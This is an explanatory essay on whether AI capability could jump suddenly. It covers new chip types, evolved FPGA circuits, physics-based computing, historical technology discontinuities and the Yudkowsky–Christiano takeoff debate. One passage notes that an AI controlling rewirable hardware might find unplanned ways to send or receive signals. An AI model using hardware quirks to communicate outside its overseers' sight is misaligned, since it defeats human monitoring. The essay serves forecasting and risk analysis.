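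Once a chip works, its makers have to produce it in quantity. Suppose a new AI chip does 100 times as much computing as the ordinary chip it replaces. Suppose also that it makes up 0.1% of the AI chips produced in its first year and that this share rises tenfold every year, which would be extraordinarily fast for a new type of hardware. Without it, the world's AI computing power would keep growing 3.4-fold a year.

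| Year | New type's share of AI chips made | Growth in world AI computing power that year | Total compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.6 times | 1.07 times |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 10% | 16 times | 8 times |
| 4 | 100% | 30 times | 73 times |

The first chip would be a discontinuity in single-chip performance. The world's total computing power would stay fairly close to the old trend for two years and then pull far ahead, so people would have time to see the change coming. A 73-fold gain equals about three and a half years of growth at the old rate. But a developer who bought all the early chips could benefit sooner than the world as a whole. In the second year of this example, the new chips would make up less than 1% of the chips but supply about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

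Reversible chips seem the least likely of the three to bring a hundredfold gain in computing per chip, because they save energy by running slowly. A thermodynamic chip might achieve that gain for sampling, if data could reach it fast enough. A quantum computer could exceed it by any margin on a problem with an exponential speed-up, and a single machine might then have a large effect, as in code-breaking.

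Quantum computing could still change AI fairly suddenly in one way. Companies might build large, reliable quantum computers for chemistry, and then a person or an AI might discover an exponential speed-up for training models. Because the machines would already exist, this would be a new kind of hardware overhang. Better algorithms have already reduced the hardware that quantum computers need. Quantum Frontiers reports that the estimated number of physical qubits required for an important code-breaking task fell in 2025 from 20 million to less than one million. But that gain reduced the hardware needed for a known speed-up, whereas a leap in AI would require a new speed-up for a task that may not allow one.

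## Could an AI gain power from physical effects that people have missed?

Reversible, thermodynamic and quantum computers would all take years to build in quantity. AI could gain computing power much sooner if a useful physical effect were already present in today's chips, or if an unknown effect were so strong that one small device could exploit it. Experiments since the 1990s have shown that an automated search can use chip behaviour that designers ignore, but no experiment has found unknown physics that would help a computer.

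### A circuit that nobody designed

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known experiment on ignored physical behaviour. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic gates a user can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other.

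An engineer would normally do this with a clock or a timing component that measures the length of each wave, but Thompson provided neither. The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's cells, each of which reacts within about 5 nanoseconds. Even the shorter wave lasts 20,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The settings for the 100 cells made up a string of 1,800 bits. Thompson started with 50 random strings and improved them with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining parts of successful strings and flipping two or three bits in each. Over 5,000 generations, the search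 tried 250,000 of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible designs, which took about two weeks at five seconds a test.

No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the best circuit worked apart from some rapid glitches, and after about 4,100 generations Thompson could see no errors.

He then held cells at a constant output to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse. Thompson thought they were probably influencing their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis suggested that the timing might depend on parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge.

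The circuit was sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and only 100 more generations of evolution were needed to restore perfect performance.

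### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment in which Layzell connected ten transistors through programmable switches and had a genetic algorithm look for an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. The target rate was 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied none. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%.

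Some other circuits scored well without oscillating. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The scoring rule rewarded a strong output and sampled it for only two milliseconds, so amplified interference could score well. One group of oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The radio is good evidence that a search can find abilities its designers never considered. An AI that controls rewirable hardware might find an unplanned way to receive or send signals, which would matter for security. But picking up a signal doesn't let a chip do more computation.

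### Why digital chips suppress these effects

A logic gate treats any voltage near the top of its range as a 1 and any voltage near the bottom as a 0, and it outputs a clean version of whichever it received. A clock makes each step wait until the voltages have settled. Small disturbances therefore disappear at the next gate instead of building up. If each step of an analogue calculation adds a random error of 1% of the full range, the typical error after 10,000 steps is √10,000 × 1%, or 100%, and the answer is worthless. A digital chip can do billions of steps without errors building up in this way.

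Suppressing the effects also makes chips interchangeable, although factories can't make two exactly alike. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four FPGAs of one model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Ordinary software runs identically on all four because the clock leaves enough time for the slowest chip. When the researchers evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to the other three, two of the copies produced nothing and the third ran at a completely different frequency.

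These effects also occur in modern chips. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a successful repeat of Thompson's tone experiment, with a setup that could test over 130 times more circuits a second than earlier attempts. But the task was still to distinguish two tones, 26 years after the original experiment.

In a data centre, dependence on one chip would be a serious handicap. A developer can normally train a model once and load the same numbers onto 100,000 chips. If the model relied on the peculiarities of one chip, the developer would have to run a separate search for each of the others, and another whenever a chip aged or was replaced. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) calls this kind of computation "mortal", because the trained network can't outlive its hardware.

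A search also has much less freedom on an AI chip than on an FPGA. The factory fixes how the transistors in an H100 connect, so software can choose only the instructions and the data. It might, for example, exploit the safety margin in the chip's speed and voltage. If an AI found a way to run every chip 20% faster without errors, the gain would equal less than two months of growth in the world's AI hardware, assuming that hardware grows 3.4-fold a year.

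### Networks trained in physical devices

Some researchers use the physical quirks of devices on purpose. A physical neural network calculates with light, magnetism or analogue electronics, and adjustable properties of the material take the place of a model's parameters. Developers can train a simulation of the device and copy the settings to the real one, but the two never quite match. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of such hardware, also lists drift, a change in the settings over time, as a problem.

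*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes a way around the mismatch between a device and its simulation. The real device processes the data, and the simulation only estimates how to adjust the settings, so training takes the device's flaws into account. *Metadevices that compute* (2026), which covers optical devices, also recommends training the network to account for flaws, noise and drift instead of only correcting them afterwards.

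So far the results are modest. In *Remotely programming the weights of a spintronic neural network* (2026), the parameters are magnetic elements that can each point in one of two directions. The training method flips a random selection of them, keeps the change if the errors decrease, and otherwise reverses it. The network learned to tell two makes of drone apart without a mistake. On each task it was as accurate as a binary perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, running as ordinary software, so training in the device didn't produce any ability that a normal computer lacks.

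In *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how badly such training transfers. They used memristors to recognise spoken digits. Memristors are components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. The memristors transformed the sound, and a small trained program interpreted their response. A program trained on one set of memristors recognised only 28.2% of digits when they connected it to another set, where guessing would get 10%. Two more programs, each trained on one of two other sets, got 67.8% and 81.8%. Training a single program on all three sets raised the score on the unfamiliar set to 92.4%.

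Thompson had proposed a similar solution in 1996, which was to evolve each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures. This approach makes physical computing more practical, but it does so by relying on what the devices have in common. In a test with a second type of memristor, Zhang and colleagues got 89.4% on an unfamiliar device with shared training and 88% by training on that device alone, so the device's peculiarities gave no measurable benefit.

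Purpose-built physical networks could still be very efficient. Momeni and colleagues cite projections that optical hardware could run language models with about 100 times less energy than the best digital electronics of 2023, and that the advantage could reach 10,000 to 100,000 times for models far larger than today's. The advantage grows with model size because, when light multiplies two lists of N numbers and adds up the results, the optical energy per multiplication can fall in proportion to 1/N, while the energy per multiplication in digital electronics stays about the same.

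They also think a commercial product would have to be thousands or even millions of times more efficient than digital chips to displace them, so a hundredfold gain wouldn't be enough. No training method they reviewed fully solves variation between copies. The hardware would also be new, so it would face the same manufacturing delays as the other unconventional computers.

### The argument from unknown physics

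A much larger leap might come from laws of nature that nobody has discovered. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) observes that people today can do things that would have looked like magic in the eleventh century, and that chimpanzees can't comprehend what humans do despite having fairly similar brains. A mind that thought much faster or better than ours might therefore gain almost any ability, including some that current physics forbids, since we may not know all the relevant laws.

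He acknowledges that new discoveries can also reveal limits. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, didn't know that nothing can travel faster than light. But he thinks uncertainty about physics should raise our estimate of what an intelligent agent could do, because the agent would look for the useful gaps in our knowledge and ignore the useless ones.

The two illustrations support different conclusions. Humans outdid chimpanzees by finding better uses for the same laws of physics, and an AI could do that too. Quantum computing is an example of an overlooked use. Physicists had the basic laws of quantum mechanics by the late 1920s, but the fast quantum method for factoring numbers dates only from 1994. The eleventh-century illustration is closer to a case of unknown laws. But people then had few precisely tested laws of nature, so a radio wouldn't have contradicted a theory that had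 passed thousands of experiments.

New theories have to agree with old ones wherever experiments have confirmed the old ones. Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, yet for a car travelling at 30 metres a second, their predictions for the passage of time differ by only about 5 parts in 10¹⁵. New physics can have large effects under conditions that nobody has tested, as nuclear energy did. It would be hard for an AI to create such conditions in a device that also computes.

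The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that the laws governing everyday matter are completely known. According to quantum field theory, if an unknown particle interacted strongly with electrons, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles should produce it. Particle colliders have searched for such particles across a wide range of energies, and other experiments have searched for weak long-range forces. Any particle still undiscovered must therefore be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to affect ordinary atoms. Computer chips consist of ordinary atoms at ordinary temperatures, so if Carroll is right, no unknown force affects how they work.

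Carroll's argument allows for new physics in black holes, the early universe and dark matter. It also doesn't imply that people have worked out everything the known laws allow. It assumes that quantum field theory is right for everyday matter, so proposals that change quantum mechanics itself are the hardest for it to rule out.

### What would different laws buy?

Computer scientists compare such proposals by how the work grows with the size of a problem. A puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible answers. Even if each answer is quick to check, a chip that checked 400 billion a second would need about 100 billion years to try them all, and each additional choice would double the time.

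Many problems in scheduling and circuit design are of this kind. The hardest of them are called NP-complete, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. A method is "fast" if its number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³, rather than like 2ⁿ. Most computer scientists believe no ordinary computer can solve NP-complete problems this fast, and they doubt a quantum computer can.

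Soap film is an early example of a physical effect credited with more computing power than it has. Bringsjord and Taylor argued in *P=NP* that it solves an NP-complete problem, connecting a set of points with the shortest possible network of lines. If you put pins between two glass plates and dip them in soapy water, the film pulls itself into a short network. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports trying this with three to seven pins. The film usually found the shortest network for three or four pins but often failed with more, and sometimes it didn't connect all the pins. It can fail because it stops at a network that no small change would shorten, even if a very different network would be shorter.

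**Nonlinear quantum mechanics** would be far more powerful. A quantum computer can put a qubit into a state that depends on how many correct answers a puzzle has, but with 100 yes-or-no choices, the state for one correct answer differs from the state for none by only about one part in 2¹⁰⁰. Standard quantum mechanics is linear, so no operation on both states can make them easier to tell apart. Abrams and Lloyd showed in *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems* (1998) that a nonlinear law could increase the difference. If each step doubled it, about 100 steps would make it large enough to detect.

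Several groups had looked for such nonlinearity in atoms around 1990 and found none. Other physicists showed that the leading nonlinear theory of the time would also allow faster-than-light signals.

Gravity might be another source of nonlinearity. Mygdalas (2026), in *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity*, considers the case where gravity is not quantum and responds to quantum matter as a common approximation assumes. A heavy, slow-moving qubit could then in principle solve NP-complete problems quickly. Mygdalas offers this as evidence that gravity must be quantum, not as a design for a computer.

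**Time travel** would allow even more. A closed timelike curve is a path through space and time that leads back to its own past. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) assumes that nature allows only consistent histories. Suppose a program receives a proposed answer to a puzzle from the future and checks it. If the answer is right, the program sends it back in time. If it is wrong, the program sends back the next answer on a list of possible answers. Receiving a wrong answer would make the history inconsistent, because the program would send back a different answer from the one it received. If the puzzle has one solution, the only consistent history is therefore the one in which the program receives that solution.

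Aaronson and Watrous prove that if computers could send data back in time, quantum and ordinary computers would be equally powerful. Either could quickly solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it would normally take. Nobody knows of any path through time that would allow this.

**Hypercomputation** means solving problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. If a rod could have a perfectly exact length, the digits of that length could in theory encode the answers to all such questions. But someone would have to cut and measure the rod with perfect precision. Many physicists expect that distances below about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length, have no meaning, in which case the length of a one-metre rod could encode only about 116 bits.

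Aaronson insists on counting every resource a proposal uses. One idea is to leave a computer running on Earth and fly away at nearly the speed of light, so that the computer works for 100 billion years while the traveller ages one year. Accelerating a 100-kilogram spacecraft to that speed would take about 9 × 10²⁹ joules, the Sun's entire output for 40 minutes. The energy needed grows in proportion to the time saved, so adding one more choice to the puzzle would double both.

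After surveying many such ideas, Aaronson suggests that the difficulty of NP-complete problems might deserve the same status as the second law of thermodynamics or the ban on faster-than-light signals. A theory that made these problems easy would then be suspect for that reason alone. This is a judgement, not a proof, and experts have been too dismissive before. Aaronson recalls that major conferences at first rejected some of the founding papers on quantum computing. But quantum computing held up when researchers closely analysed the resources it needs, and it probably doesn't make NP-complete problems easy.

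Even if Aaronson is right, that wouldn't put a low ceiling on AI. According to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017), NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and many of these problems are easy in typical cases. The human brain probably has the same limits, yet people do science and run companies. An AI could do both better than people without being able to solve every NP-complete problem.

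### Does the brain use physics that computers can't?

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that human understanding relies on physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, ordinary chips could never fully match a human mind, and a new machine that used the same physics might suddenly overtake those chips.

Penrose starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose says that a mathematician can nevertheless see that this statement is true, so the mathematician's mind can't be following those rules. The usual objection is that the statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent, and people can't be sure that their own reasoning is consistent.

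Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the physics takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. Quantum states there would collapse through an undiscovered effect of gravity. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that contact with the surroundings would destroy such states within 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second or longer to act. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different process from theirs. They estimated that the states would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or longer if the material around the tubes shielded them.

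The disagreement is large because the answer depends heavily on assumptions about the inside of a living cell. But even long-lasting quantum states wouldn't establish Penrose's main claim, because an ordinary computer can simulate any standard quantum system, though perhaps very slowly. The claim also requires a new physical law that no computer can simulate.

Recent AI results make that law less necessary as an explanation. Penrose's main example was mathematical insight, and in 2026 AI systems on ordinary chips proved major theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Computation alone can therefore do much of what he thought required something more, although these results don't reveal how human mathematicians think.

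### Weighing a possibility that has no mechanism

For unknown physics to cause a jump in AI, a useful effect would have to exist, appear under conditions that a laboratory can create, speed up the calculations AI needs, and reach working machines quickly. If each of these had a one-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the combined chance would be one in 625, but no data support those numbers or any others. Yudkowsky's point about intelligent agents bears on only part of this, because a smarter mind is more likely to find an effect that exists but doesn't make the effect more likely to exist.

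Yudkowsky himself gives some evidence against the most dramatic possibilities. If time travel to any date were possible, we might expect to see time travellers. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why nobody from another star has reached us. He also worries that the argument from unknown physics seems impossible to defeat, which would make it insensitive to the facts. His own case for an intelligence explosion doesn't rely on that argument.

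The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, his later book with Soares, doesn't either. In it, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* starts from existing transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest nerve cells fire about 100 times a second. Even if reproducing one nerve signal took 1,000 switching steps in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. That is an estimate of what transistors might allow. Present models write 35 tokens a second, which is only about four times as fast as people think, by Epoch AI's measure.

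Three findings could make a physics-driven jump more likely. The first would be a departure from linear quantum mechanics that independent laboratories could reproduce. The second would be a device whose lead over the best ordinary method kept growing with the size of the problem, even after researchers counted all the energy, time and precision it used. The third would be a side effect in existing chips that produced a large gain on useful work across thousands of chips that weren't used to find it.

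Until then, saying that physics hasn't ruled out such an effect is not a forecast, because it doesn't specify how large the effect would be or when someone would find it. The same argument could be made for a setback, since nobody has ruled out an undiscovered obstacle that will make chips harder to improve than engineers now expect.

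## How often do technologies jump, and is AI likely to be an exception?

A leap in computing from new physics would be unusual, but discoveries in physics have caused large jumps before. One survey of past technologies found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once. Two of them, the first nuclear weapons and a new kind of superconductor, followed closely from such discoveries. Surveys like this also give a base rate for jumps, which one can adjust for whatever is special about AI.

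### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, collected likely cases from the researchers' knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each case, the researchers chose something measurable, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and gathered historical data on it.

They then compared each new record with the trend up to that point. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years and called a jump large if it was at least 100 years. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the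 new record.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 (32%) had a large, robust one. On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound for technologies in general, because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Grace (2020) concludes in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the results, that jumps are more common than the earlier work suggested, though still not that common. This slightly weakens AI Impacts' case against a jump in AI, because many of the replies in its review of arguments about AGI depend on jumps being rare. The group wrote that review when it had verified only around five jumps.

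The size of a jump also depends on what one measures and which trend one expects to continue. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was roughly 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already hyperbolic (accelerating towards infinity at a finite date), as the data suggest. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was more than 2,000 years ahead of trend in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

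Measuring jumps in years of past progress makes large jumps much easier in slow fields. The tallest structures took 7,000 years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, so the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser was over a thousand years ahead of the trend. If AI training methods improve threefold a year, a century of progress is an improvement of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times, which no single advance could plausibly bring. Gains far too small to count in the survey could still transform AI. The survey is therefore better evidence against jumps of a century than against the smaller jumps that matter in AI.

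### Two jumps that came from physics

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of an explosive. Over about a thousand years, that number rose from around 0.5 to 2, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 11 doublings, or over 5,000 years. AI Impacts' own calculation gives about 7,000 years.

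The main cause of the jump was a new source of energy. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, so even a crude nuclear bomb far outperformed any chemical explosive. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on developing the bomb.

The jump in power per kilogram didn't clearly make explosions cheaper. AI Impacts estimated the cost of an explosion equal to one ton of TNT, in roughly 2014 dollars:

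| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bombs, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bombs, 1946, including development and factories | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons in a 2013 US plan | $400 |

The comparison is rough, because the prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear figures cover whole weapons. Still, the first nuclear bombs were probably not dramatically cheaper than conventional explosives for the same energy, and the large savings came later. A new kind of computer could similarly bring a huge gain in energy efficiency but at first little or no gain in computation per dollar.

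The superconductor case took less money and had less effect. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature for any known material was about 4 kelvin in 1911 and still below 30 in the early 1980s. The leading theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related material reached 93. That second gain, of 58 kelvin, equaled about 140 years of progress at the average rate up to 1986 of 0.41 kelvin a year.

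Within a few years the temperature record for superconductors passed 130 kelvin, and then progress nearly stopped. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record at ordinary pressure stood at about 133 kelvin for more than 30 years before researchers raised it to about 150. Superconductors still need costly cooling, which limits them to niche uses such as medical scanners and particle accelerators.

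A jump often comes with a change in the speed of later progress. Grace found sharp changes in the growth rate in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly, and the faster progress may not last, as the superconductor record shows.

Two jumps don't show that discoveries in physics reliably cause them. From a quick count, Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 scientific advances of similar importance, though probably far fewer immediately gave people a new ability. Penicillin was among them, but AI Impacts found no jump in the figures for syphilis, one of the main diseases it was first used to treat.

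### A broader list of technologies

Estimating how often ordinary technologies jump requires a sample that wasn't chosen for its jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to build one from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list. After reading about each, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, so the rate of big jumps was 24%.

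That is surprisingly high for ordinary technologies, given that AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in only 32% of trends it had picked as promising. Different standards explain much of the gap. Sempere relied on judgement and included cases without good data, such as radar, which improved very quickly during the Second World War, while AI Impacts required measurements and a clear earlier trend.

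One commenter pointed out that Sempere's figure is roughly the share of all technologies that look like strong candidates, while AI Impacts' figure is the share of strong candidates that pass its tests. Multiplying the two gives about 8%. Sempere reached the same number by assuming that a third of the 12 big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard, which makes 4 of the 50 technologies.

Sempere considers that standard too strict because it excludes the fall in book prices after the invention of printing. AI Impacts excluded it because prices had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment, so the second fall wasn't clearly out of line with the first.

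Broad fields are also more likely to see a jump, because they contain more technologies that could jump. Sempere's list includes categories as broad as robotics and as narrow as condoms. AI is a broad field, so a jump somewhere in it is more likely than a jump in any particular ability. But a jump in diagnosing cancer would matter much less for safety than one in predicting world politics.

For AI, Sempere guesses that there is a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, with a 2% chance each year if AI is a technology that jumps at all. Over ten years, that comes to

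0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 5%.

Sempere says this adjustment wasn't principled, and that such estimates may apply only while people do the research.

Another commenter doubted that the whole exercise helps with AI risk. They argued that, with enough hindsight, specialists can find a smooth curve behind almost any development, even if other people had no time to react. For example, European shipbuilding may have progressed gradually, but the Aztecs encountered the results suddenly.

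### From apes to humans

A common argument for treating AI as an exception is based on human evolution. Humans achieve vastly more than other apes, despite being closely related to them. If a small biological change brought such a large gain in ability, a small advance in AI might do the same.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering. By that measure, early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives. If evolution had selected for human-like achievements, it could probably have produced chimp-sized brains that were somewhat worse at them than human brains, and the improvement would have looked gradual. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared inventions, not to much greater individual intelligence. If so, language models may already have had much of this benefit, because they learn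 from human writing.

A related argument is that if brain size is the main difference between humans and other apes, a modest increase in size had enormous effects, and giving an AI more hardware might do the same. AI Impacts replies that if hardware mattered that much, developers would already be using as much of it as they could get by the time AI reached any given ability. More hardware could cause a jump only if the opportunity to use it appeared suddenly.

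A hardware overhang would be an opportunity of this kind if a new algorithm or the end of a pause let developers use it. AI Impacts doesn't fully address this. In its review, it mentions that researchers may already have the right algorithm and only need more hardware, and it promises a "forthcoming section" on discontinuity in hardware, but the page doesn't contain one.

### Thresholds

A small gain in ability can have a large effect when it crosses a threshold. For example, boats may improve gradually until they can reach the next island. Thresholds caused some of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' survey. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest ocean liners. But no aircraft could fly that far until 1919, when aircraft were about four times as fast as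 liners, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped.

Missiles are a clearer case. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its launch speed. Grace calculates that a missile needs at least about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest aircraft on the route in 1945 averaged 288. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to far exceed the speed record, and someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

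AI Impacts replies that a jump in performance need not bring a jump in value for money. If a gun becomes 100 times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second, gun makers will spend up to nearly 100 times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed may then jump, but the new gun also costs far more.

The survey gives this some support. Trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Nuclear weapons also fit, since they jumped in power per kilogram but not clearly in cost-effectiveness.

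The reply works only if people know about the threshold in advance, because they can't gradually use up a gain they don't know about. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* says that a few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally thought them impossible. According to AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised it could, so the bomb was probably worth building before anyone knew it was possible.

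Human ability might be a threshold, since an AI slightly better than people may be worth far more than one slightly worse. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and that AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks. Companies can also combine people and AI, so they need not wait for a system that replaces a person completely. These arguments are less convincing for long unsupervised tasks, where small gains in reliability matter a great deal.

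### Missing insights or steady investment?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated these questions in writing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had predicted in a 2018 essay that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. For that to happen, AI would have to transform the economy well before the most powerful systems arrived.

Christiano's main reason was competition. If a company can raise enough money to train a world-changing system, somebody could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a slightly worse one and earned enormous profits. As more money enters the field, developers use up the easy improvements, and it becomes harder for anyone to get far ahead cheaply. Christiano accepts that progress can jump in neglected areas. He thinks Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved so abruptly because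 a large laboratory took on a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and even then the jump was equivalent to only a few years of progress.

Yudkowsky objects that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have almost none of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but none of the human ability to reach the Moon. Evolution reached humans at all, and with few genetic changes, which suggests to him that a small change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities. AI researchers might come across a similar change, whatever evolution was selecting for.

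He also uses the example of a nuclear reactor. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become

1,000,000 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 45 if k is 0.999, or
1,000,000 × 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22 billion if k is 1.001.

A self-improving AI might cross a threshold like a nuclear reactor's, below which its improvements die out and above which they grow. But the reactor example doesn't show how fast AI would improve after crossing it. A reactor goes through many generations of neutrons in a second, whereas AI research has to wait for experiments and training runs.

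Yudkowsky also doubts that investors will find the right path in time. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane in a small workshop, despite all the money other people were spending on transport. In his view, companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI while the decisive system comes from a neglected project. Steven Byrnes's small team with a brain-like algorithm would be an example.

Nuclear weapons partly support both Yudkowsky's view and Christiano's. As Yudkowsky would expect, the key discovery came from outside the explosives industry, and the industry's earlier spending on chemical explosives didn't make the jump smaller. But the cost figures fit Christiano's expectation that even a dramatic technical advance may not be good value for money at first.

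A sudden increase in spending might also cause a jump. In the discussion of Sempere's list, one commenter compared a hypothetical secret trillion-dollar project with the AI projects of the time, which cost roughly $100 million. Spending 10,000 times as much would have put the secret project only just under four years ahead of the trend, because the computation used in the largest training runs was growing so fast. The largest developers now spend billions, so a secret project would have a smaller lead.

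### What would settle the argument?

Christiano said that rapidly rising investment and AI products whose value grows smoothly would support his view, among other things. He suggested that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would start below $10 million a year and double every year after that. The sudden appearance of a product worth $100 billion a year would count against his view. So would research that produced something worth far more than it cost, although he allowed for a tenfold return in a case chosen because it succeeded.

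Yudkowsky agreed that 10% annual world economic growth, clearly caused by widespread use of AI, would look like Christiano's forecast coming true. Sudden jumps in revenue from a product such as Codex would favour his own view. But he expected regulation and slow adoption to limit AI revenue, so a lack of jumps would be only weak evidence against his view. The strongest evidence for it would be an AI that suddenly became able to do almost anything, and he thought this would happen very shortly before a catastrophe.

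Christiano objected that Yudkowsky shouldn't claim credit for surprising events he hadn't predicted. The complaint is fair, though a theory can be hard to test early and still be true. In a later published conversation between them, Yudkowsky named a result that he thought contradicted Christiano's view, if true. The program EfficientZero had reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play.

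Christiano and Yudkowsky found one concrete disagreement to bet on, which Christiano describes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies' systems reached gold-medal level that year.

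Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano on such questions. Christiano notes that a smaller adjustment would be reasonable, since neither had studied the question carefully. The bet is also only indirect evidence on the main dispute, whether AI's ability would jump, because it was about when AI would win gold.

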